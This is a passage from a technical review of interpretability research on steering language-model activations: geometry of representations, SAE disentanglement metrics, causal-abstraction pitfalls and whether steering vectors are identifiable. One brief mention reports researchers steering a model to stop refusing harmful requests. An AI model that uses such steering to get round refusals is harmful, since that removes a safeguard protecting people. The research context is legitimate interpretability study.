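Steering is harder because the vector from Monday to Tuesday differs from the vector from Tuesday to Wednesday. Each step around the circle turns by about 51 degrees, so no single vector means "one day later". A researcher would have to rotate the activation within the plane of the circle or use a different vector for each starting day. Lee and colleagues also list a study that found that models represent numbers as spirals in two-digit addition.

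Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more radical departure from linear structure in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single running vector. When trained to repeat sequences, the networks stored each item's position in the magnitude of its vector, in layers like those of an onion, rather than in a separate direction for each position.

A one-dimensional example shows why this defeats a linear probe. Represent the letter A as 1 and B as −1, and multiply the second letter by 0.1 before adding it to the first:

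| Sequence | Stored number | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| BB | −1.1 | B |
| BA | −0.9 | A |
| AB | 0.9 | B |
| AA | 1.1 | A |

The second letter alternates along the line, so no threshold can separate A from B. A network can still recover the second letter by working out the first, subtracting it and decoding what remains. In this code, magnitude indicates position, not intensity, which conflicts with the scaling principle. But Hewitt notes that these recurrent networks are not obviously similar to large language models, and ran the steering experiments partly to find counterexamples closer to everyday practice.

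### The angle and length of activations

If language models used onion-like codes for ordinary concepts, the length of an activation might reveal them. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on the original activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Probes on the original and rescaled activations were about equally accurate, while probes on length alone did little better than chance.

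This suggests that these concepts are stored in the direction of the activation. It doesn't rule out every way of encoding a concept by magnitude, because two activations of the same length can have very different projections onto a concept's direction. It is also consistent with Hewitt's experiments, in which changing the length of the steering vector changed the direction of the resulting activation too.

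The study also shows that α is hard to interpret because the same value changes the angle and length of different tokens' activations by different amounts. Suppose two activations have lengths 10 and 20, and both are at right angles to a concept direction s of length 1. With α = 10, adding αs turns the first activation 45 degrees toward s and makes it 41% longer, but turns the second only 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer.

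To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva set a target γ for the cosine between the steered activation and s, then compared methods that reach the same angle but end at different lengths. Spherical steering rotates the activation and keeps its length. Another method adds whatever multiple of s produces the right angle. If the activation starts at right angles to s, addition multiplies its length by 1/√(1 − γ²), an increase of about 5% when γ is 0.3 and 40% when γ is 0.7.

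At high γ, keeping the original length often did much more damage to the model's general abilities and to its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to γ = 0.7 and also made them 20% longer, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8 compared with rotation alone. Scores on the target concept varied by only about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried, from 10% shorter to 20% longer.

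They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the steered concept. Another possible explanation is that extra length limits how much later layers can change the activation's direction. Most of these models rescale an activation before each layer processes it, so the next layer receives almost the same input whatever the activation's length. The layer then adds its output to the original, unscaled activation, and a given output turns a long vector less than a short one.

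For these concepts, direction mostly determines what steering does, and length affects how well the model keeps working. Aparin and Gaintseva tested only one layer per model and only difference-of-means vectors, so other concepts and vectors may behave differently.

### The cost of dropping linearity

If concepts need not be directions, researchers could search for them with more flexible methods, but a flexible enough method can find almost anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, which intervenes on a network's activations to test whether the network implements a proposed algorithm.

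One of their tasks uses texts in which two people appear and one of them gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict "Juana" as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. To test it, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Train a reversible function, the alignment map, that turns an activation into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable.
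2. Run the model on two texts, and replace those coordinates in the first text with the ones from the second.
3. Reverse the map to get an altered activation, and let the model continue from it.
4. Check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes fairly mild assumptions. The set of inputs must be countable, as the set of texts is. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer, and for each possible answer, every layer must have an activation that leads to it. The network must also have enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

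Under the first two of these conditions, a complicated map can identify the exact input from its activation, like a lookup table. Since every answer has some activation that produces it, the map can then turn the altered coordinates into an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice when they tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name task. With nonlinear maps, they matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, even though these models had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the match for the largest model improved roughly in step with its ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

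This seems to favor linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. Linear maps sometimes gave the right answer more often than the model did, so they too may have learned part of the task. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss concepts that a model uses, while nonlinear maps may find concepts that it doesn't use, and no principle determines how complex a map should be.

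The same problem would affect nonlinear steering. A large enough network that edits activations could make a model produce almost any output, so its success would provide little evidence about how the model represents the concept. Adding a vector limits how much the steering method can do by itself, but this is only a partial safeguard, because gradient descent fit four tasks into one of Hewitt's directions.

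Testing on new examples partly solves this problem. An alignment map that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on another set, which suggests that it had memorized names instead of finding the variable for their order. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the concept is linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes as the maps become more complex.

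Hewitt advises expecting that any intervention may affect a network in complicated ways, and relying on thorough evaluation. This makes it more important to test steering vectors at the strengths and in the combinations that people will use.

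## Whether concepts that occur together can be told apart

The kind of thorough evaluation Hewitt recommends is difficult on ordinary text because nobody has labels for every concept in it, and researchers can't choose how often two concepts occur together. Mueller and colleagues avoided both problems by generating their own sentences, so they knew every label and could control how often a scientific sentence was also positive.

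### Sentences with four known labels

A computer grammar, which combines words and sentence patterns at random, produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each has a label for four concepts, with eleven possible values in total:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

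"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is a positive sentence about science in the active voice and present tense. A typical negative fantasy sentence describes a malevolent dragon damaging a corrupted land.

The concepts are uncorrelated by default. Mueller and colleagues created a correlation by raising the share of positive sentences among science sentences, in steps labeled from 0.1 to 1.0. They left the test sentences uncorrelated, so a feature that had merged science with positivity would fail on negative science sentences and positive news sentences.

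They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used the activations to train linear probes, which need labels, and four kinds of autoencoder that don't: ReLU SAEs, Top-K SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders and SpADE. SpADE activates a feature according to how close an activation is to a learned point, so it can capture concepts with irregular shapes. For comparison, they included SAEs that other researchers had trained on large natural-text datasets.

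### Five measures of separation

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the recovery score from the earlier tests of sparse shift autoencoders, measures whether each concept has one feature that tracks it. For each concept value z_j, one finds the feature f_j that correlates with it most strongly in the training data, then computes that correlation again on the test data:

MCC = average over j of |corr(f_j, z_j)|

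Mueller and colleagues average over the values of each concept first, and then over the four concepts.

The MCC is misleading if the concepts are correlated in the test data. Suppose a feature is an equal mixture of two concepts that vary by the same amount and have a correlation of ρ. Its correlation with either concept is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71 when ρ is 0 and 0.97 when ρ is 0.9. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the MCC of thoroughly mixed features approaches 1 as the concepts become fully correlated. Using test sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated prevents this error.

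The other four measures come from a framework called DCI-ES. Two of them start from a classifier that predicts a concept from all the features and gives each feature an importance:

- Disentanglement is high if a feature matters for only one concept. For feature i, it is D_i = 1 + Σ p_ij log p_ij, where p_ij is the share of the feature's total importance that goes to concept j.
- Completeness is high if a concept depends on only one feature. For concept j, it is C_j = 1 + Σ q_ij log q_ij, where q_ij is the share of the concept's total importance that comes from feature i.
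- Informativeness is the accuracy with which a probe predicts the concept from all the features.
- Explicitness is high if a very simple probe does this as well as a complex one. It is 1 minus the normalized area under the curve of the probe's error against its complexity.

The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts for D_i and the number of features for C_j, so both scores run from 0 to 1. With four concepts, a feature that matters only for tense has a disentanglement of 1, and one that matters equally for all four has a disentanglement of 0. If a concept depends equally on 10 features out of 1,000, its completeness is 1 − log 10 / log 1000, or about 0.67.

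### One concept per feature, several features per concept

All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but relatively low on completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but a typical concept was spread over several features.

To find out how many features represent each concept, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features. Accuracy leveled off at about ten features for most of the autoencoders, but was still rising at 50 for ReLU SAEs. The feature splitting described earlier therefore occurs even for concepts as simple as past tense.

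The high disentanglement scores are weaker evidence than they look, because scores can rise with the number of features even when the features still mix concepts. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues built artificial features that mixed several concepts, and disentanglement was about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept and about 0.80 with ten. The SAEs here have thousands of features for eleven concept values. Good accuracy with only ten features is better evidence that the SAEs organize the concepts well, because matching it took more than ten of the raw coordinates of Gemma's activations.

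The MCC of probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 between concepts in the training data, then declined. Probes had the highest scores of any method up to a correlation of 0.9, so a probe trained on labels is generally the better choice when the concept is known in advance. Among methods that don't use labels, sparse shift autoencoders and Top-K SAEs did best, though Top-K SAEs did less well on positive sentiment.

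Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice as the correlated pair and got similar results. One difference was that SAEs trained on natural text found past tense much better than those trained on the generated sentences.

### Can any method survive complete correlation?

Surprisingly, the MCC of sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady even at a correlation labeled 1.0. Mueller and colleagues write that the theory behind the method predicts this, but they also accept that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without assumptions.

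The theory doesn't predict this. The recovery theorem excludes concepts that always change together and, as Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues note, data with only a finite set of possible changes. A generated sentence is either about science or not, so the theorem doesn't apply to these data, however strongly the concepts are correlated. The original experiments also didn't test complete correlation, since each word pair in their "correlated" dataset was either English–French or English–German.

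This is probably because the correlation labeled 1.0 is only partial. According to Mueller and colleagues' description of the data, only science sentences become more positive, while the other domains keep an even mix of sentiments. At the highest setting, every science sentence is positive, but so are a third of the other sentences. If the four domains are equally common, the ordinary correlation between "science" and "positive" is only about 0.58.

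The method learns from random pairs of sentences, and many of these still separate the two concepts. For each kind of change, the table gives the share of pairs and the number of coordinates needed to describe the change, both with two separate vectors and with a mixed vector for "science and positive" plus a vector for "positive".

| What changes | Share of pairs | Separate vectors | Mixed vector and "positive" |
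|---|---|---|---|
| Science alone | 12.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Positivity alone | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 25% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.875 | 0.75 |

So there is plenty of evidence for telling the concepts apart, but the description with the fewest nonzero coordinates is the wrong one. (By the sum of absolute values, which the method limits in practice, the separate vectors win narrowly if they are orthogonal.)

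A method that learned the mixed vector could still get a good MCC, so a flat MCC does not rule out a badly contaminated steering vector. The method's first coordinate would correlate perfectly with science, even though steering with its vector would also add positivity. The second coordinate would equal positivity minus science, which correlates at about 0.74 with positivity on the uncorrelated test sentences. Because positivity is one of three sentiments and sentiment is one of four concepts, this would lower the MCC by only about 0.02.

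The comparison with other methods is also weakened because Mueller and colleagues trained the sparse shift autoencoders on each model's final layer and the other autoencoders on a middle layer. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to attribute differences in results to the methods, but report that the other autoencoders did worse on the final layer in early trials.

### Steering one concept at a time

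Based on the disentanglement scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering a feature to change its own concept and few others. If steering failed, they thought the reason would be that one feature out of ten was too weak to change its concept.

For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated best with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They also added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the change to the feature could affect the result. They then used a probe on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of all eleven values changed.

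Let S_ij be the change in value j when they steered the feature for value i. They define two ratios:

selectivity of feature i = |S_ii| / Σ |S_ij|

independence of value i = |S_ii| / Σ |S_ji|

Both sums run over the values j of the other concepts. For science, the sums leave out the other domains, because making a text more scientific should make it less like news. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its target with its effects on the other concepts. Independence compares the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept with the effects of other concepts' features on it.

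Both ratios divide the intended effect by all the unintended effects combined, so they are not shares of a total. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal, and a perfectly selective feature would have an infinite ratio.

| Autoencoder and model | Training correlation | Mean independence | Mean selectivity | Highest selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, Gemma | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Top-K, Pythia | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
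| Top-K, Pythia | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Top-K, Gemma | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Top-K, Gemma | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Sparse shift, Pythia | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift, Pythia | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1.29 |

Steering generally raised the target concept, but it also changed many others. A selectivity of 0.25 means the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine values, so each is on average about half as large as the intended effect. At 0.84, the highest mean selectivity in the study, each is about 15% as large.

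These numbers depend partly on how the effects are counted. A push toward the past tense raises "past" and lowers "present", so it counts twice. Adding more concepts to the test would lower every ratio even if every effect stayed the same, so the ratios can't be compared with those from a study that measures different concepts.

Co-occurrence in the autoencoder's training data doesn't explain the poor selectivity. Features were unselective even when the correlation between concepts was 0.1. Raising it to 0.9 made Top-K features less selective in Pythia but more selective in Gemma.

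Choosing the wrong features doesn't seem to explain the poor selectivity either. Since the features that detect a concept are often not the ones that produce it, Mueller and colleagues also chose features by their estimated effect on the final probe. These features had much larger effects but were, if anything, slightly less selective.

### How effects can add without staying separate

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. If the features don't interact,

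change from steering both = change from steering the first + change from steering the second

They tried strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 to 1.00 in every case they report.

This may seem to contradict the finding that single features affect many concepts, but the two are compatible. Here is an invented example with three features and three concept values, in which the numbers are changes in log-odds:

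| Feature steered | Science | Positive | Past | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4/3 = 1.33 |
| Positive | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Past | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Science and positive together | 5 | 5 | 3 | |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the science and positivity features don't interact. But steering only the science feature also raises positivity by 2, and this off-diagonal effect shows that steering can be additive without being selective.

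Suppose the later layers and the probe together are linear, so that they turn a change x in the activation into a change r · x in the positivity reading, for some fixed vector r. Adding two steering vectors x_1 and x_2 then adds their effects, because r · (x_1 + x_2) = r · x_1 + r · x_2. But the science vector still changes the positivity reading unless it is orthogonal to r.

Sparse shift autoencoders change the final layer, which is also the layer the linear probe reads, so additivity is close to guaranteed for them. The result is more informative for the SAEs in the middle layer, because several nonlinear layers lie between the change and the probe. Those layers evidently respond nearly linearly to these changes.

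Hewitt's two vectors, whose sum triggered a third task, are a reminder that this may not hold for vectors trained to break it.

When the effects of two features are additive, someone who has measured each feature's side effects separately can predict the side effects of using both. Mueller and colleagues also warn that two features can operate without interacting and still both change the same concept, so researchers have to measure the effects of steering directly.

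### How far the steering result reaches

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a study with four concepts, all categorical, can show that steering may be unselective but not how often it is. The sentences in their study are also much simpler and more uniform than the text normally used to train SAEs.

A more serious concern is that the effects were measured with probes, which may misread steered activations. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, and concluded that the probes weren't responsible for the side effects. But they made this check on natural activations rather than steered ones. Suppose a sentiment probe gives some weight to a direction along which natural activations hardly vary. That weight would have almost no effect on the probe's accuracy. But steering with a feature at five times its maximum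 activation could move the activations far along that direction and change the sentiment reading a great deal, even though the text the model writes might be no more positive.

Some generated text does suggest that the mixing is real. Steering Gemma toward science after "Once upon a time," with a Top-K SAE trained on uncorrelated data produced a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained at the highest correlation, the story was about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition, so it was still medical but more positive. However, these are a few selected examples from the most extreme setting.

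A feature that represents only one concept can still have a real effect on another. If scientific writing in the model's training data used the passive voice more often than other writing, making the model's writing more scientific should also make it more likely to use the passive. Balancing the generated sentences can't remove an association the model had already learned. The experiment therefore can't distinguish this effect from that of a feature that partly represents the passive voice itself.

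### What remains outside a concept's directions

Because a concept is usually spread over several features, it also matters how much of it lies outside the one a researcher has found. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measure this for whole subspaces, meaning all the combinations of a few directions. They train classifiers on the part of each activation inside the subspace and on the part outside it:

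| Measure | Definition | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept inside its subspace | High |
| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept outside its subspace | Low |
| Purity | Error for another concept inside the subspace | High |
| Interference | Error for another concept outside the subspace | Low |

One experiment used representations from BERT, an older language model, of short biographies, each labeled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. An ordinary linear classifier found a direction that predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy. After that direction was removed, a new classifier still reached 98.7%. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, found a direction that predicted gender just as accurately, but removing it cut accuracy to 58.6%, not far above the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender.

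High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a direction contains all of a concept. Mueller and colleagues don't measure leakage directly, but their finding that a concept takes about ten features to represent suggests the same conclusion.

One concept can also be separable from another without the reverse being true. The LEACE direction for gender gave no information about profession, and removing it raised the error for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. But the LEACE subspace for profession predicted gender with 73.4% accuracy, and removing it raised the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Profession takes up many more dimensions than gender, so its subspace has more room to overlap with other concepts, while a single gender direction can hardly distinguish 28 professions. A claim that two concepts are separate is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which one the researcher reads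 or removes.

Whether two concepts can be told apart can also depend on how much of a concept one wants to capture. In a speech model called HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues looked for a subspace that identifies the speaker. A 40-dimensional subspace held little information about speech sounds, which could be identified from it with 11% accuracy. But it missed much of the speaker's identity, because speakers could still be identified with 39.7% accuracy from the dimensions outside it. Enlarging the subspace to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions captured nearly all of the speaker's identity, reducing the accuracy outside it to 6.9%, but also raised the accuracy for speech sounds inside it to about 70%.

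All four measures concern reading, so they leave open what would happen if someone steered along these directions.

### A concept the prompt never mentions

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) provides evidence about control and about larger models. It tests Gemma-2 on prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the correct continuation is "Ottawa". The prompt never mentions countries, but the answer is easier to work out if the model first identifies Canada.

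The experiment tests whether the model represents the country separately from the question about it. One prompt asks for the capital of the country containing Birmingham, and another asks for the calling code of the country containing EPFL, a Swiss university. The experimenters copied the output of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, from the second prompt into the first. If those heads carry "Switzerland" and nothing about calling codes, the model should answer "Bern", which is not the answer to either prompt.

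In the 27-billion-parameter model, copying just two heads in one layer often had this effect. In one set of tests, the predicted capital entered the model's top ten next tokens at least 73% of the time and came first more than 40% of the time. Without the copying, the capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The outputs of these heads were also more similar for prompts about the same country than for prompts about different ones, whatever the prompts asked.

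These results came from prompts with 20 worked examples. With only two examples, the heads already distinguished countries to some extent, but copying them had little effect on the answer. So a model can represent a concept separately before it makes much use of it. This is another reason reading a concept and controlling it can give different results.

The 2-billion-parameter model had a weaker, noisier version of the same mechanism and was much less accurate on the task. Mueller and colleagues steered only this model and a smaller one, so their results may overstate how entangled concepts are in bigger models.

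That is only a possibility, because the two studies changed models in different ways. Mueller and colleagues pushed a feature far beyond its normal range. The Gemma-2 study copied activations that the model had produced itself, which later layers are more likely to process normally. It also checked that the country carried over from one question to another, but not whether anything unrelated changed.

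## Whether a steering vector picks out one direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a vector can make a model's text more formal without being the model's own direction for formality, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect.

### Vectors that leave the output unchanged

At small strengths, steering changes the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens by about

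αJv

The matrix J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one token's score rises as one number in the activation rises. J depends on the layer and the prompt.

Suppose v_0 is a vector for which Jv_0 = 0. Then

J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv

so v + v_0 steers just as v does, as far as this approximation goes. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v_0. The vectors that J sends to 0 make up its null space. If activations have d dimensions and J has rank r (the number of independent ways in which the scores can change), the null space has d − r dimensions.

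For example, suppose activations have three numbers and there are only two tokens, "sincerely" and "please". Let J have the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). It sends (1, 1, −1) to 0, so adding any multiple of that vector changes neither score:

| Steering vector | Change in "sincerely" | Change in "please" | Cosine with (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1, −1) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.82 |
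| (0, −1, 1) | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −2, 2) | −1 + 2 = 1 | −2 + 2 = 0 | −0.33 |

All four vectors have the same effect, even though the third is orthogonal to the first. Removing the part of each vector that lies along (1, 1, −1) always leaves (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). The outputs determine only this remaining part of the steering vector.

### Experiments on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector v from 50 prompt pairs at a middle layer. They then steered the models on 100 new prompts, first with v and then with v plus a random unit vector orthogonal to v. Classifiers scored how strongly the generated text showed the trait.

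Cohen's d measures the gap between the two sets of scores as the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Chance alone would produce about 0.11 with 100 independent scores on each side, so the average scores were about as close as such a test can show. But in a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the mean d was above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

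They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations for the same prompts. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but Cohen's d never exceeded about 0.25 in magnitude. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and Cohen's d was 0.19.

### Whether real models have a null space

The toy example has a null space because it has fewer tokens than activation dimensions. Real models have more tokens than dimensions. Gemma-2-2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,304 dimensions, so J can have full rank, in which case it sends only the zero vector to 0. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their result needs J to have rank below d, and they expect this in large models on general theoretical grounds. But they estimated the size of the null space from how activations vary across prompts, not from J, and that variation doesn't show which directions later layers respond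 to.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exactly how each layer of Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes in its input. A typical layer stretched some directions 100 to a million times as much as others. These ratios are finite, so no layer shrinks any direction exactly to 0, and neither does a chain of these layers.

Many directions may still have almost no effect. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' matrices together and computed the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the response is spread across. It was about 436 out of 4,096 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole model. This supports a weaker version of the argument, in which Jv_0 is small instead of 0. A few extremely strong directions lower the effective rank even if hundreds of others have noticeable effects, so the 6.7 doesn't mean that only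 seven directions matter.

A steering vector also has to work on many prompts, and v_0 must be null for all of them. Suppose a second prompt in the toy example gives J the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The vector (1, 0, 0) still raises only "sincerely", but (2, 1, −1) now raises "please" as well. Only the zero vector is null for both prompts.

In an earlier version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that only the intersection of the null spaces matters. Their example uses prompts that all ignore the same 900 or so dimensions, but whether real prompts do this needs to be tested.

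Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define a matrix Σ that would answer the question, the average of JᵀJ over prompts. The value vᵀΣv is the average squared length of Jv, so it is 0 only if v has no effect on any of the prompts. They estimate that Σ has an effective rank of about 1,990 out of 2,304 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, which would make any shared null space small. However, they inferred this rank from the number of influential SAE features instead of computing Σ. Their 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end exceeds the number of dimensions, so the question remains open.

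### Whether the vectors steered at all

When Venkatesh and Kurapath compared token scores directly, the random additions moved the scores 54% to 105% as far as steering did. Vectors in a null space would not have moved the scores, so the experiments don't show that the additions were in one.

The earlier version explains the unchanged trait scores differently: a random vector changes many token scores in no consistent direction. This could well be right, but it would mean that the two vectors produce different outputs and that a classifier for one trait doesn't detect the difference.

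Adding a random vector to the formality vector v would probably leave the trait score unchanged even if formality had exactly one direction. In a space with so many dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any given direction, so adding it barely changes how far v moves activations along the formality direction. The test therefore can't distinguish a model with one formality direction from a model with many.

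It is also unclear how much v changed the trait scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the scores from α = 0, the unsteered model, up to α = 3, but don't report figures for how much steering changed them. The earlier version, which covered formality, politeness and humor and used simpler scoring, gives reason to doubt that v had much effect. It also tested the random vectors without v, and they achieved 96% to 102% of v's "efficacy". A null vector used alone should do nothing, so if a random vector scores as high as v, the likeliest explanation is that neither moved the score much from where it started. The abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an ICLR listing of the paper, instead presents a similar range of 95–100% as evidence of equivalence.

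The earlier version also predicts that equivalent vectors will give highly correlated scores across prompts, but the correlations it reports range from −0.03 to 0.41.

Weak steering could explain the sentiment vectors too. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of −0.54 and exactly the same effect on the output, then at most (1 − 0.54)/2, or 23%, of each vector's squared length can affect the output. That is possible, but two vectors that both barely affect the output would give the same result. The minus sign means little in any case, because a principal component can point either way along its line.

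Braun and colleagues provide better evidence that different vectors can steer toward the same behavior. The vectors from their seven styles of prompt often pointed in different directions, yet all steered toward the intended behavior on average. Unlike the random additions, these vectors had a measured effect compared with the unsteered model. They may still share a useful component.

### Directions that later layers treat differently

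Two vectors that get the same score from a trait classifier may still affect the model differently. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations toward various directions and measured the angle at which a much later layer's activation changed noticeably. Small rotations had almost no effect. On most prompts in Gemma-2-9B, rotating toward difference-of-means directions for wealth and gender had a larger effect than rotating toward random directions.

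They then rotated activations toward mixtures of two directions and summarized the results with an exponent p. After adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, a mixture needs no larger push than the pure directions when p is 2, but a larger one when p is above 2. The median p was 2.30 for pairs of difference-of-means directions and about 2.0 for pairs of random ones. As they tilted the difference-of-means directions toward random orthogonal ones, p fell steadily to 2. Difference-of-means directions also gave values above 2 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

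Later layers seem to respond slightly more to v than to an equally large mixture of v and a random direction. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone to have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim warn that searching for the highest p finds directions that don't otherwise behave like features.

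The flat response to small rotations is a further problem for the null-space argument, because J only describes how the model responds close to the unsteered activation. A direction that seems to have no effect there may have a large effect at the strengths people use for steering.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors

The random additions were orthogonal to v but left v in place. A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat instead tested whether orthogonal vectors could replace the original. The original vector, added at layer 8, made the model answer in Python code. The experiment used gradient descent to search for a new vector, orthogonal to the first, that produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16 on one prompt. It repeated this search many times, keeping each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

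Most of the first 800 or so vectors made the model write code, and they worked on other prompts too. The model's activations have only 2,048 dimensions. If the vectors' effects had matched exactly in the linear approximation, the difference between any two of them would lie in the null space, which would then have at least 799 dimensions.

The new vectors had to have a length of about 20, though, compared with 7 for the original. At length 7, the ones tested had no effect. This suggests another explanation, that each new vector may work mainly through a small component along the same "code" direction. The squares of the cosines between mutually orthogonal vectors and any given direction add up to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors have equal cosines with the "code" direction, each cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 then moves the activation by up to 0.7 along that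 direction, which is perhaps enough to produce the effect.

On this account, the model could have a single direction for code and still respond to hundreds of orthogonal vectors. Averages of several vectors, rescaled to the original length, also produced code, as expected if the vectors share a component. The experiment didn't check whether ordinary code moves activations along any of these vectors, which would be better evidence that the model uses them.

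### Activations that no prompt produces

A vector can also work by putting the model in a state that no text would produce. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu reason that the possible prompts can be listed one by one, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The probability that a steering vector moves one of these points exactly onto another is zero. They prove this for difference-of-means vectors as well as random ones. Even if a vector is designed to match a natural activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

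They also searched for matching prompts in three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, using an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations one token at a time. The algorithm recovered prompts from natural activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The closest tokens usually formed the original prompt, which produced unsteered behavior.

In another test, researchers steered a model to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to get the same result by filling the prompt with examples of compliance. With 32 to 64 examples, the model often complied, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples, so similar behavior came from different internal states.

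This shows that a steering vector can produce a behavior without revealing how the model normally produces it. The theorem is less informative about meaning, because it would apply equally to a vector that captured formality perfectly. A more important question is whether the steered activation is close enough to a natural one for later layers to process it normally. Mishra and colleagues leave that question for future work.

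### Meaning and control

The fact that a vector v makes text more formal doesn't show that v is the model's representation of formality if other vectors would have produced the same outputs, though this inference is common. It is weakest for vectors trained by gradient descent to produce desired outputs, since nothing in the training selects the representation vector over others that work equally well.

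Activations can help identify a concept's representation even when outputs can't. Venkatesh and Kurapath let the researcher see activations at the steering layer, but treat two vectors as equivalent whenever they give the same outputs. Even if v and v + v_0 are equivalent in this sense, finding that texts that differ only in formality have activations that differ by v and not by v + v_0 is evidence that v represents formality. Balanced pairs of prompts can supply this evidence.

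The distinction matters if someone reuses a steering vector to read or remove a concept. In the toy example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1) steer identically on the first prompt, but their dot products with the activation (2, 3, 1) are 2 and −2. A monitoring tool could therefore report opposite results depending on which of two equally good steering vectors its developer found.

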